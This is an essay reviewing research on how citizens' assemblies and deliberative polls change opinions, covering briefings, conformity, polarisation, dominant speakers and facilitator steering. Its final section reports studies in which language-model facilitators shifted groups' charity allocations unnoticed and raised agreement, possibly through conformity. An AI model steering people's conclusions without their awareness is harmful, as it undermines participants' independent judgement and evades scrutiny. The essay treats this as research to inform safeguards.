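Over a single weekend, participants in a mini-public read, listen to experts, talk with each other and are away from their normal routine. Organisers who want to protect them need to know which of these experiences changes their minds.

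An Irish project called We the Citizens tried to separate the effects of information and discussion at a trial citizens' assembly in 2011. On the Sunday morning, the 100 people attending discussed whether Ireland should close its budget deficit by raising taxes or cutting spending. The organisers sent the same briefing papers to another group, who had been interested in attending but couldn't, and later re-interviewed 101 of them. A further control group of about 400 was interviewed twice but received no papers.

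O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, report large shifts among people who attended the deliberation. Opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 percent, support for water charges rose from 62 to 85 percent, and opposition to selling state assets rose from 49 to 91 percent. People who only received the briefing papers showed no significant change on any of these issues.

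The two groups weren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't assign people to them at random and those who attended were more interested in politics to begin with. Nobody knows how many of the others read the papers. Those who attended also heard two experts in person, so the difference between the groups reflects the whole morning and not just the conversation.

Net movement can understate total movement. If ten readers turn against a tax and ten others come round to it, the percentages stay the same although twenty people have changed their minds. When O'Malley and colleagues measured how far individuals moved in either direction, the assembly members moved more on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. These two results are the clearest evidence that discussion moves opinions,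 but the two experts agreed with each other on both subjects, so this is also where the effect of discussion is hardest to separate from the effect of expert agreement. The journal version, *Does talking matter?* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2019), still concludes that deliberation had an effect separate from information.

Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether information or discussion moves opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. O'Malley and colleagues cite two cases where most of the change came before the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer questioned the 12 members of a citizens' jury between the evidence and the discussion, and found that the evidence had mattered most. In a Danish poll on joining the euro, opinions changed more between recruitment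 and reading the briefing than over the deliberation weekend. Neither result is conclusive, because the jury was very small and the Danish study had no control group, but both are a reason to check the briefing as carefully as the discussion.

### Thinking alone and thinking together

People who receive a briefing may not think about it, in which case comparing them with people who discuss the issue measures effort more than the effect of conversation. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues therefore added a group who had to think on their own. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to consider immigration reform. The senators did not attend the sessions, but participants knew that the senators would receive a report on the results.

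The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the public condition, 198 people discussed the options by text in moderated groups of two to nine, for up to an hour. In the private condition, 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a survey designed to stop them rushing ahead. In the third condition, 102 people could look at the material or skip it.

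Across 41 questions about the benefits of taking part, people in the public condition scored 5.8 percentage points higher than those who could skip the material, and people in the private condition scored 3.3 points higher. These figures don't measure how far opinions on immigration moved. They average together things like satisfaction, knowledge, enthusiasm and trust in government. The differences between the categories are more informative:

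- Discussion raised people's sense that they had learned something or changed their minds by 9 points, against 5 points for thinking alone.
- Thinking alone raised scores on a factual quiz by 7 points, against 4 points for discussion, though that difference could be due to chance.
- Discussion raised enthusiasm about the issue by 9 points, against 3 points for thinking alone.

These results call for some caution because attending a scheduled chat was harder than completing a survey at any time, so different kinds of people may have dropped out. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the results to make the groups comparable. If the pattern holds, people can learn the facts about as well by themselves, without group pressure, and conversation mainly adds engagement and a feeling of having changed, which may not be accurate.

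### Which arguments carry weight

*Beyond Polarization* analyzes the transcripts of a third online poll, held with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions in 2021. The poll's 617 participants discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a wealth tax. The paper used language models to code 6,232 statements for whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether the statement contained a new idea, and how well the speaker justified it. It then compared the average scores for each room with the change in its members' opinions.

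In rooms where people spoke in favour of a proposal, opinions moved toward it. Each extra point of support, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on the 11-point opinion scale. The link was stronger where speakers justified what they said. Where a room's justification score was one point above average on a scale of five, each extra point of support was associated with a shift of about 2.1 points. The novelty of what speakers said made no detectable difference.

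These are correlations, and there was no control group. People won over by the briefing would speak in favour of the proposal and report a changed opinion even if the discussion had no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers separately examined people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 percent of the room. Their opinions also moved with the room's, by 1.2 points for each point of support. This makes it less likely that speakers were only announcing earlier changes of opinion, although the silent participants had read the same briefing. The coding is also imprecise. When four graduate students judged whether 40 of the statements supported or opposed a proposal, all four agreed on only 15, and the model was about as close to the consensus as any one of them.

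The finding may not show that reasons win arguments, because the model's instructions defined a justified statement as one that "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". Under that definition, the widow who told the retired teacher about her husband's death would score well, but a careful argument from principle might score badly. *Beyond Polarization* recommends that facilitators encourage people to back up their positions with examples and evidence. That seems sensible, provided somebody also asks whether the examples are typical.

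### People often don't notice that they have changed

The simplest way to find out whether a mini-public changed someone's mind is to ask them. Researchers tested how well this works in two experimental mini-publics in Finland, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after, and also said whether they agreed that their position had changed.

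Most participants said their opinion hadn't changed (78 percent in the nuclear power group and 72 percent in the immigration group). Their answers bore little relation to the shifts for or against the issue that the questionnaires measured, with correlations of 0.07 for nuclear power and 0.19 for immigration, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. People were somewhat better at noticing when they had switched sides (0.19 and 0.24). Those who had moved further toward the extreme they already favoured were more likely to say that nothing had changed (−0.32 and −0.20). Participants were no more aware of their changes when their group had to write a joint statement, or when it mixed supporters and opponents of immigration.

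The correlations may understate how well participants know themselves. A person who goes from opposing immigration to strongly opposing it could reasonably say that her position is the same. Some of the measured change must also be noise, given how much people in the Meta polls' control groups changed their answers without any discussion. Someone who ticked "agree" one month and "somewhat agree" the next may be right that he never changed his mind.

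Even so, self-reports are a poor way to detect steering. If a slanted briefing made a group more extreme, its members might still answer no when an exit survey asked whether the event had changed their views. A yes isn't much more useful, because it doesn't show what caused the change. The Finnish results also suggest that the 9-point rise in felt change that Minozzi and colleagues found may reflect a lively conversation more than revised opinions.

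Organisers can measure opinion change better by recording participants' views beforehand and comparing any changes with those in a control group. They can also vary one suspected influence at a time, such as the order of the speakers, and see whether the groups end with different opinions. This test works even if participants don't notice that their opinions have changed.

### Whether values change too

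All these results concern policies, votes, feelings about opponents or the experience of taking part. A change in values could explain some of them, but as with the bus driver's view of nuclear power, the ratings alone don't show whether people's values changed or they were responding to new information.

Two findings offer indirect clues. In the senators' experiment, people who thought alone did at least as well on the quiz as people who talked, but felt less changed. Conversation may do something besides supply facts, such as alter which facts seem important, but it could just as well merely make people feel that they have changed. After America in One Room, participants' new policy views faded, which suggests that most didn't leave with new values that they kept applying to immigration or the economy. This isn't conclusive either, because new values can fade too.

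A better test would have participants assume the same facts before and after the event. Organisers could ask them to suppose that admitting 10,000 more refugees would cost each household exactly $20 a year, and then ask whether the country should admit them. Someone who says no before and yes afterwards can't be responding to new information about the cost. They may have learned something else, such as the danger refugees face, so the question would have to specify those facts too. By adding a control group and repeating the question several months later, organisers could start to see whether a weekend of discussion changes what people care about and whether the change lasts.

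## Conformity, polarisation and dominance in small groups

Even a questionnaire that holds all the facts fixed can't show whether participants changed their minds because of the reasons they heard or because of the people around them. The retired teacher may have come to support assisted dying because the widow's account taught him something, or because he noticed everyone else at the table nodding. People in groups seek approval, avoid disagreement and defer to members who sound confident or have high status. If most of the group already takes one side, they may also hear mostly that side. All of this can move opinions further than the reasons justify.

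### Agreeing without being convinced

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In ordinary conditions, they got it wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Asch then put each person in a group of eight whose other members were secretly working for him and gave the same wrong answer. The error rate rose to 36.8 percent, and 70 percent of people followed the group at least once in twelve questions.

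The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* that a single opponent didn't increase errors. Two opponents raised them to 13.6 percent and three to 31.8 percent, but larger majorities raised them only slightly more. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three-quarters. People also made far fewer errors when they could answer in private.

Asch's subjects didn't exchange reasons, and it would be hard to argue that two lines match when one is obviously longer. Nobody can check the answer to a question like assisted dying by looking, so other people's opinions may count for more. Sunstein describes how this can build into a cascade. For example, one member of a group says she opposes legalisation, and an undecided member follows her. A third gives up a mild preference for legalisation because two people have spoken against it, and a fourth would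 need a lot of confidence to contradict all three. The group seems to agree, although only one person arrived with a firm view.

People join a cascade either because they think the others must know something or because they privately disagree but want to keep the group's good opinion. A secret ballot helps only with the second reason.

### How like-minded groups become more extreme

In Sunstein's definition, group polarisation happens when members of a group move toward a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. This differs from the everyday meaning of polarisation, in which a society splits into opposing camps.

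The effect first appeared in experiments on risk. Stoner gave management students twelve dilemmas, such as whether someone with a secure job should join a new company with an uncertain future. The students answered alone, reached unanimous decisions in groups, and then recorded their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups made riskier decisions than their members had made alone. Afterwards, 39 percent of private opinions had shifted toward risk and 16 percent toward caution. Later experiments found that initially cautious groups became more cautious after discussion.

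Conformity alone can't explain polarisation, because people who only wanted to fit in would stop at the group's average. One explanation is social comparison, in which someone who thinks he is a little more daring than most people may find that the others are just as daring, and then take a more daring position to stay ahead of them. Learning the others' positions, without any discussion, produces about half of the shift toward risk.

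The other explanation is that members hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour. If eight of ten members favour legalisation, the group will come up with more arguments for it than against it, and most members will hear some supporting arguments they hadn't thought of. This can happen even if everyone is honest, listens carefully and feels no pressure, so it is harder to guard against than bullying.

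Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, tested the idea on political questions with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform, which suggests that members were not just conforming in public.

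A more extreme view isn't necessarily worse. Sunstein points out that group polarisation probably helped the movement to abolish slavery. But if members changed their views because they had heard mostly one side, the discussion gives them little reason to trust their new opinion.

### The test in 21 deliberative polls

Mini-publics usually mix people with different opinions, so the Colorado results may not apply to them. Luskin and colleagues looked for distortions in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each combination of a group and an issue it discussed as one group-issue pair, which gave them 2,601 pairs. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated three measures for each pair:

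- Homogenisation = standard deviation before − standard deviation after. The standard deviation measures how spread out opinions are, so a positive result means that members became more alike.
- Polarisation = (mean after − mean before) × S. S is 1 if the group's mean started above the midpoint of 0.5, and −1 if it started below. A positive result means that the group moved toward the nearer extreme.
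- Domination = (mean after − mean before) × R. R is 1 if the group's advantaged members started above the group's mean, and −1 if they started below. A positive result means that the group moved toward the advantaged members' initial view.

The advantaged members were men, people with above-median education or people with above-median income. A fourth version counted only those with all three advantages.

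Suppose the bus driver's group starts with a mean of 0.60 on nuclear power and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the men in it start with a mean of 0.70. Afterwards the group's mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.22. Homogenisation is 0.03, so the members' views are slightly more alike. Polarisation and domination are both −0.05, because the group moved toward the midpoint and away from the men's initial view.

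Across all the pairs, the results were:

| Measure | Average | Share of pairs in which it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (four versions) | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These averages are tiny. In a group of 20 with a moderate spread of opinion, homogenisation would reach 0.015 if one person near each end of the scale moved a tenth of the scale inward. A group of 20 whose average answer started at 0.6 would have a polarisation score of −0.025 if five people lowered their answers by a tenth of the scale.

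Participants changed their opinions by 0.203 on average. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further whether advantage was measured by gender, education or income.

Luskin and colleagues infer that people mostly changed their minds by weighing arguments. If they had been seeking approval or deferring to high-status members, all three measures should be well above zero. Weighing arguments can move people in either direction. Good discussion should moderate views that one-sided news or like-minded friends have pushed toward an extreme, but it may move people away from the middle if they were there because they had never thought about the issue. If these two groups are about equally common, the averages should be close to zero.

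One weakness of the inference is that averages near zero can hide large movements in opposite directions. The typical group's mean moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other, which implies that the groups that polarised moved roughly 0.08 toward the extreme while the rest moved roughly 0.10 the other way. Some of that movement is chance, since the groups had only about 15 members each, but some groups may have polarised through peer pressure while others moderated for good reasons.

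The measures also can't detect a slanted briefing. If a briefing pushed every group 0.1 toward nuclear power, groups that began at 0.6 would polarise by 0.1 and groups that began at 0.4 would moderate by 0.1. With equal numbers of each, average polarisation would be zero. The domination measure wouldn't reliably detect a forceful speaker whose influence came from personality rather than sex, education or income.

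Finally, Fishkin and Luskin were testing their own method, deliberative polling, which they have long worked on together. This makes tests by other researchers more valuable, though it doesn't make the figures wrong, and their data are public.

### A test with random seating

Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a one-day event that AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities in June 2010 to discuss the US budget deficit. The analysis covers 2,793 people at 339 tables. The organisers shuffled cards with table numbers before handing them out, so chance determined whether a liberal sat mostly with liberals, mostly with conservatives or with a mixture.

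People's views shifted in proportion to the leaning of their table, or by less than that. Sunstein's account would have predicted disproportionately large shifts, to the left among liberals at strongly liberal tables and to the right among conservatives at conservative tables. Participants who thought their discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. The participants were volunteers, and about a fifth of those who completed the first survey didn't complete the second, but the random seating makes the study strong evidence about the influence of tablemates.

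The finding is only partly reassuring. Tables didn't become echo chambers, but a participant's conclusion still depended to some extent on which table she happened to be assigned to. Someone reflecting on her values might be uneasy to learn that she would have reached a different conclusion at another table.

### Why the wider literature is split

*Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviews 80 published studies of discussions, from short classroom sessions to citizens' assemblies that lasted several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 reported that discussion increased polarisation and 31 reported that it reduced it. These totals count every study equally, so an experiment with a few dozen students has the same weight as a national poll. A meta-analysis would pool the results and give more weight to larger or more precise studies.

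The studies also define polarisation differently. In some it means a group moving toward one extreme, and in others it means a group splitting in two. Just over half of the discussions lasted a day or less, and 15 of the studies covered discussions of less than an hour. Discussion reduced hostility between groups in 54 percent of the studies that examined it and increased it in 25 percent. Results for opinions were less encouraging, with 34 percent of studies finding less polarisation and 42 percent finding more.

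Results also differ by discipline. Among political science studies, 59 percent found that discussion reduced polarisation, compared with 16 percent in social psychology. Researchers may be publishing what their field expects. Psychologists also tend to study short discussions of a set problem, while political scientists more often study events with briefings and trained facilitators, which could explain much of the difference in results.

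### Who speaks, and whom others follow

Critics of deliberation argue that its emphasis on reasoned argument favours people who already know how to talk that way. Researchers tested this using transcripts of more than 9,000 speaking turns from Shaping Our Future, a May 2021 online deliberative poll of about 600 young Americans, mostly students.

Men spoke 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. White participants and people who already had a degree also spoke longer than others. Men, white participants and degree holders also gave more arguments for or against the proposals. On the first day, which was about electoral reform, 61 of 589 people never spoke. The odds of staying silent were almost four times as high for people with less education as for those studying for a bachelor's degree. The second day was about climate jobs and economic inequality.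 Among people who spoke that day, those with less education talked 26 percent longer than the bachelor's students. The subject may affect who feels qualified to speak.

The people who talked more didn't clearly have more influence. By Luskin and colleagues' measure of domination, groups moved toward the advantaged members' initial view in 48 to 58 percent of cases, depending on who counted as advantaged. For men, the figure was 55 percent of 448 group-issue pairs. Flipping a fair coin 448 times would give a split that uneven only about one time in 40, but the pairs aren't independent and the researchers tried eleven definitions of advantage, so this is at most weak evidence that men dominated.

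They also checked whether people moved toward the most vocal quarter of their group, and found a general effect on only two of the eight proposals. Participants moved toward the vocal members on ranked-choice voting, but support for a proposal about who should benefit first from a climate jobs programme fell as the gap with the vocal members grew. Less-educated participants seemed more inclined to follow the vocal members on a wealth tax and a regional minimum income. Deference may therefore depend on the topic, which an average across topics would hide.

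Other research suggests that the rules of a discussion affect how much women speak. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker studied groups without a moderator and found that women spoke less than men unless the group had enough women or had to decide unanimously. Even equal speaking time may not give women equal authority. In an experiment by Beauvais, the same argument carried less authority when it came from a character who appeared to be a woman.

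A group loses something when some members speak less than others, even if the advantaged speakers don't shift the final vote. Members can't consider an argument that nobody makes, and a participant who stays silent misses the chance to test her own reasons against the others' questions.

### Discussion in a divided society

Group pressure might be worst when a political question is tied to people's identity. In *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place*, Pow and Garry compared two mini-publics in Northern Ireland. One discussed the region's constitutional status, which divides its two main communities, and the other discussed social care, which is much less contentious.

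Participants rated the quality of discussion higher in the constitutional mini-public, but significantly fewer of them reported changing their opinions. The higher ratings suggest that people can discuss a bitter subject respectfully in a well-designed setting. But participants were rating their own discussions, and they may have been comparing the event with the arguments they had feared.

The second result is harder to interpret because people are poor at noticing changes in their own opinions, as the Finnish experiments found, and someone whose community has strong expectations may be reluctant to admit a change. But the result does fit Sunstein's account. In experiments with groups split into two opposed camps, discussion brought members closer together on obscure facts but much less on familiar public controversies such as capital punishment. People have usually already heard the main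 arguments on such controversies, so another discussion adds little.

If the same is true of deeply held values, a mini-public may help people understand their opponents without changing what either side cares about. Organisers shouldn't treat that as a failure, because a person can examine a value carefully and decide to keep it.

### Designing groups so that reasons count for more

Luskin and colleagues attribute their results largely to the design of deliberative polls, but note that there is little systematic evidence on each feature's effect. The case for four of these features rests mostly on comparisons between kinds of events that also differ in other ways.

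**Mixed groups.** *Deliberation and polarization* covers studies of group discussion. Discussion reduced polarisation in 55 percent of the studies with mixed groups and increased it in 26 percent. In the studies with like-minded groups, of which there were only 11, it reduced polarisation in 27 percent and increased it in 64 percent. Random assignment usually produces a good mixture, but it can leave someone without an ally, and having an ally made a large difference in Asch's experiments. If 10 percent of the other participants share someone's view, that person has a 39 percent chance of being the only one who holds it in a random group of ten. Organisers could use the first questionnaire to seat people who share a minority view in pairs. They should then publish the seating rule, because anyone who can seat participants by opinion can also isolate dissenters.

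Organisers who mix views in a group must also judge which ones to include. Sunstein accepts that no group has time for every position, and argues that organisers can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. That is probably true for a question about a stadium, but on a moral question people may disagree as strongly about which views are reasonable as about the question itself.

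A balanced briefing presents arguments that the members might not think of themselves. It also helps groups whose members know different things. In one experiment, groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had only some of the facts. Almost none of the groups chose correctly, because members tended to mention information that supported the emerging favourite and leave out the rest. If everyone has the same briefing, members don't have to rely on each other to raise facts that count against the favourite.

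**Confidential answers.** A private questionnaire lets people disagree without risking others' disapproval. In the Colorado experiment, however, anonymous opinions also became more extreme. Anonymity during the discussion may even increase polarisation. In another experiment that Sunstein describes, groups polarised most when members sat at computers in separate rooms and the researchers had emphasised the group's shared identity. An online mini-public should therefore keep questionnaire answers confidential but let participants see one another, and avoid addressing them as a team.

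**No forced consensus.** When a group has to agree, members have a reason to give way to whichever side is ahead. Deliberative polls don't ask for a joint statement, and they discourage people from announcing their conclusions during the discussion. In the research on women's voices, however, requiring unanimity made women more likely to speak, perhaps because the group couldn't decide without them. An assembly that must produce recommendations could keep some of the protection by letting members vote secretly and record dissent. Unlike the Snohomish assembly, it could also hide the count until everyone has voted.

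## How facilitators steer a discussion

Rules against forced consensus only work if somebody enforces them during the discussion. In most mini-publics the facilitator does this, and the facilitator has more control over the conversation than any member.

Suppose the retired teacher's group spends an afternoon on assisted dying, and the facilitator privately supports legalisation. She never says so, but when two hands go up, she decides who speaks. When a man complains that the local hospice is short of money, she decides whether that is on topic. If a nurse says that some of her patients would feel they ought to die, the facilitator might rephrase this as a concern about safeguards, which makes it sound like a problem a well-drafted law could fix. She can close the subject right after a moving story or let someone respond first. She also chooses which remarks go on the flip chart, where the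 group will look when it writes its recommendations.

A facilitator can steer a discussion through small choices, such as which member to call on. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and nobody can tell what a member she passed over would have said. She may not notice the pattern herself. Open advocacy is easier to deal with because members can hear it and object. It is also easier to study because researchers can script it.

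### Moderators who took sides at Yale

Spada and Vreeland wrote such a script for an introductory politics course at Yale University in 2007 (*Who Moderates the Moderators?*, 2013). The 107 students chose their course requirements by a majority vote that bound the whole class. They didn't know they were in an experiment.

The students met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. They spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or a short one and a long one, and then voted by secret ballot. They did the same for the exam, choosing either one final on the whole course or a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures.

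For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the moderator to stay neutral or to back one option. Moderators who took a side read out an argument for it at the beginning, halfway through and at the end. The argument for the long paper, for instance, was that finding ideas is the hardest part of an assignment and that three papers would need three ideas. These moderators could also nod or shake their heads while students spoke, but they could do nothing else to sway them.

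In both discussions one option was far more popular than the other. The share of students who voted for it was:

| Popular option | Neutral moderator | Moderator backed it | Moderator backed its rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three short papers | 83% | 97% | 62.5% |
| Midterm and final | 94% | 97% | 74% |

On the writing requirement, a moderator's backing raised support for the popular option by 14 percentage points and for the unpopular option by 20.5 points. On the exam, backing the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by about 20 points. Backing the popular option made no detectable difference, but support had little room to rise because nearly everyone chose that option anyway.

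These estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 20.5-point effect runs from almost zero to 41 points. Even that interval may be too narrow, because Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent of one another, although members of the same group heard the same discussion. The results also come from a single class, in which about 80 percent of students leaned the same way on each question before the discussions began.

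The moderators gave arguments along with their endorsements, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some students may have deferred to a graduate student. Others may have realised that three papers need three ideas, which is a good reason to change one's mind, although the moderator never mentioned the opposing reasons.

Moderators elsewhere can do much more than read a script. One of the researchers sat in on the council that helps set the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt people, shout, and warn critics of the city government that their projects would get no money. Spada and Vreeland therefore suspect that their experiment understates the problem.

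The researchers also gave some groups, again at random, a strict rule that nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. The rule raised support for the unpopular option on the writing requirement by 17 points, whichever side the moderator took. It had no detectable effect on the exam question, perhaps because so few students held the minority view. If the first result holds up, a rule that looks neutral can change a vote almost as much as a partisan moderator can. That isn't necessarily bad, since the rule may have given the minority a hearing it wouldn't otherwise have had.

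### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

At a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state, citizens met around the country to discuss economic priorities. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random, so consistent differences between leaders' meetings probably came from the leaders themselves. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) found that who led a meeting accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes on many of the questions.

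They describe a simple model for interpreting such a figure. A group chooses between two options, and a leader who dislikes its choice can reverse it with probability β. Suppose half the leaders favour each option and groups left alone would also split evenly. A group then picks the first option with probability 0.5 + β/2 under a leader who favours it, and 0.5 − β/2 under one who doesn't. The leader's preference explains β² of the variation in results. If it explains one-third, β is about 0.58, so leaders overturn more than half of the decisions they dislike. With other starting splits, β can be lower, but never below the share of variation explained.

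The forum's questions were more varied than this, and leaders may have influenced groups without trying to get their way. The groups' answers tended to match their leaders' preferences, but the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, when a leader might have already adopted the group's view.

It is also unclear whether leaders changed anyone's mind. In surveys of individuals before and after the forum, only one question showed a significant shift (the average preferred tax rate fell from 16 to 11 percent). Leaders may have persuaded people in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the averages. Or, since the same person ran the discussion and reported its result, leaders may have changed the reported results more than people's views. Humphreys and colleagues suggest that future experiments separate the two jobs. Organisers could do the same by having someone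 else take the notes and letting members correct them.

### What happens without a facilitator

Organisers who distrust facilitators could leave them out. In June 2019, researchers working with the city administration of Magdeburg, Germany, compared three ways of running a discussion. They divided 17 residents into three groups and gave each group up to three hours to suggest ways to make the city centre better for pedestrians.

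In a group of five people with no facilitator, two members did much of the facilitator's job, though nobody had chosen them for their fairness or skill. The group received only instructions, a map and some templates to fill in. One man soon proposed a procedure. Others frowned or leaned away, but nobody objected, and he ended up speaking for 31 percent of the time, more than anyone else. After he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting, the members made a woman the note-taker, and she used the template's headings to keep them on each subject until they had finished with it.

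The second group had seven people and a professional facilitator, who mixed whole-group discussion with work in pairs and alone. They were the most willing to work with others on improving the city afterwards, scoring 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in the group without a facilitator.

The remaining five sat in a row and spoke only to their facilitator, who drew ideas from one person at a time and wrote them on flip charts. This strict method produced the fewest interruptions. Members reported hearing much more varied perspectives than the other groups (4.2 out of 5, against 1.8 without a facilitator and 1.3 with the mixed method), but they found it hardest to contribute their own ideas. Their willingness to work with others was only 3.2.

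Each method was used with only one small group, so any of these differences could be due to the people in the room. Speaking time was about equally uneven in every group, even under the strictest facilitation, and the two quietest members of each group were women.

Leaving facilitators out might also make polarisation worse. In an experiment with like-minded groups, Strandberg and colleagues (2019) found less polarisation when a trained facilitator upheld discussion rules. Spada and Vreeland point out that deliberative polls have moderators, while the laboratory groups that polarised did not. They suggest that professional moderators, many of them trained in conflict resolution, may prefer agreement and unintentionally nudge people toward it. If so, the near-zero polarisation that Luskin and colleagues found in 21 deliberative polls may be partly due to the moderators, and not only to people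 weighing arguments.

### Choosing and rotating facilitators

Training can teach facilitators not to argue for a side. Some evidence suggests that this matters more than how active they are. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues in which moderators expressed no views, and participants reached similar policy opinions whether their moderator was active or passive. But training can't remove a preference that the facilitator doesn't know about, and people who trained together may share one.

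Organisers can ask facilitators about their own views beforehand and pair people who disagree, so that each can notice what the other lets pass. They can also warn participants that moderators sometimes influence discussions, because research shows that forewarned people resist persuasion better. A warning is most useful against open advocacy. It helps less when a facilitator keeps a question from being raised, because participants then have no stated opinion to discount.

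Random assignment stops an interest group from placing a friendly facilitator with the members it wants to win over. It also helps facilitators' individual biases cancel out across groups. Suppose each facilitator shifts a group's average by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 6 points on a 100-point scale. Across 20 groups with different facilitators, the error in the overall average has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points (6 / √20). But if the organisers recruited all 20 facilitators from a charity that campaigns on the issue, and they share a 3-point lean, that lean still shifts the overall average by 3 points.

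Averaging across groups also doesn't reduce a facilitator's influence on the teacher himself, who spent the event in one group with one facilitator. Rotating facilitators would help him more. If four facilitators with equal influence each lead his group for a quarter of the time, the standard deviation of their combined effect falls from 6 points to 3. But each new facilitator has to learn who has been quiet and which points the group left unfinished. Random assignment also lets researchers test for facilitator effects afterwards, as in São Tomé.

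### A moderator that only follows rules

The automated moderator on Stanford's platform removes many of these opportunities. It has no stake in the outcome, can't nod in approval, and doesn't rephrase what people say. *Beyond Polarization* explains that parallel rooms use the same agenda and settings, so every group gets the same treatment, and outsiders can inspect the rules before anyone speaks.

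The rules can still favour some people over others. A 45-second limit suits someone with a slogan or a short anecdote better than someone with a long chain of reasoning, or someone speaking a second language. A queue gives turns to those who ask for them. When a group votes to move on, the majority can close a subject before the minority has finished. These rules aren't aimed at a particular conclusion, but even when they apply equally to everyone, they will help the supporters of a proposal if those supporters are more fluent or more confident than its opponents.

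In the Shaping Our Future poll, which took place on this platform, men spoke longer than women despite an equal time limit. The platform may still do no worse than a human moderator. *Beyond Polarization* cites earlier research in which groups on the platform were as satisfied as face-to-face groups and took turns as evenly.

Organisers could, for example, reserve a first turn for everyone, as at Yale, or require more than a simple majority to close a subject. Each rule change would favour somebody, so organisers should settle the rules before they know which side will benefit.

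### Language models as live facilitators

Unlike a queue, a language model can prompt a speaker for a reason or detect that the group has dropped a point. It is also much cheaper than a professional facilitator, who typically charges $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). But it restores the facilitator's power to rephrase and summarise, which fixed rules remove.

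The most direct evidence on steering comes from Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of three divided a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Groups discussed each choice by text for five minutes. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people each completed one round with no facilitator, one with a model that mainly summarised, and one with a model that followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

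Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but both changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the models kept restating the splits that participants had proposed, which turned unusual proposals into reference points. Summaries could plausibly steer a group this way, but that doesn't by itself explain why groups gave less to this charity in particular. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers compared nine charities, so the result needs to be replicated.

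Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. People took turns about as unevenly as before and wrote slightly fewer messages, while the summarising model wrote more words than the three humans combined. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the models shifted the allocations, so satisfaction surveys would not have detected the steering.

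Human facilitators with different leanings may offset one another across a large event. If the same model facilitates every group, its lean is present in all of them, and assigning it to groups at random does not reduce it. Organisers could use several models, or leave some groups without a model for comparison.

Other experiments test whether models help groups pool information, using tasks like the job-candidate one, in which each member knows different facts. Alsobay and colleagues, at Microsoft, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups worked alone, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, and others had an untrained human or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and got the least active members to contribute more, so the groups shared more information. But neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators improved the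 groups' final decisions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a system that intervened only when intervening seemed useful. After each message, GPT-5, which wasn't given the right answer, scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for a neglected option. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70. Among 138 groups of three, 56.5 percent of those with a facilitator chose the best job candidate, compared with 32.6 percent of those without. The newer model, the better timing and the smaller groups could each explain why this worked when GPT-4o's regular posts hadn't.

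Facilitated groups also exchanged about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so part of the gain may have come from getting people to agree. That is welcome when the facts point to one candidate, but a question like assisted dying has no correct answer to check against, and a facilitator that increases agreement there may be producing conformity.

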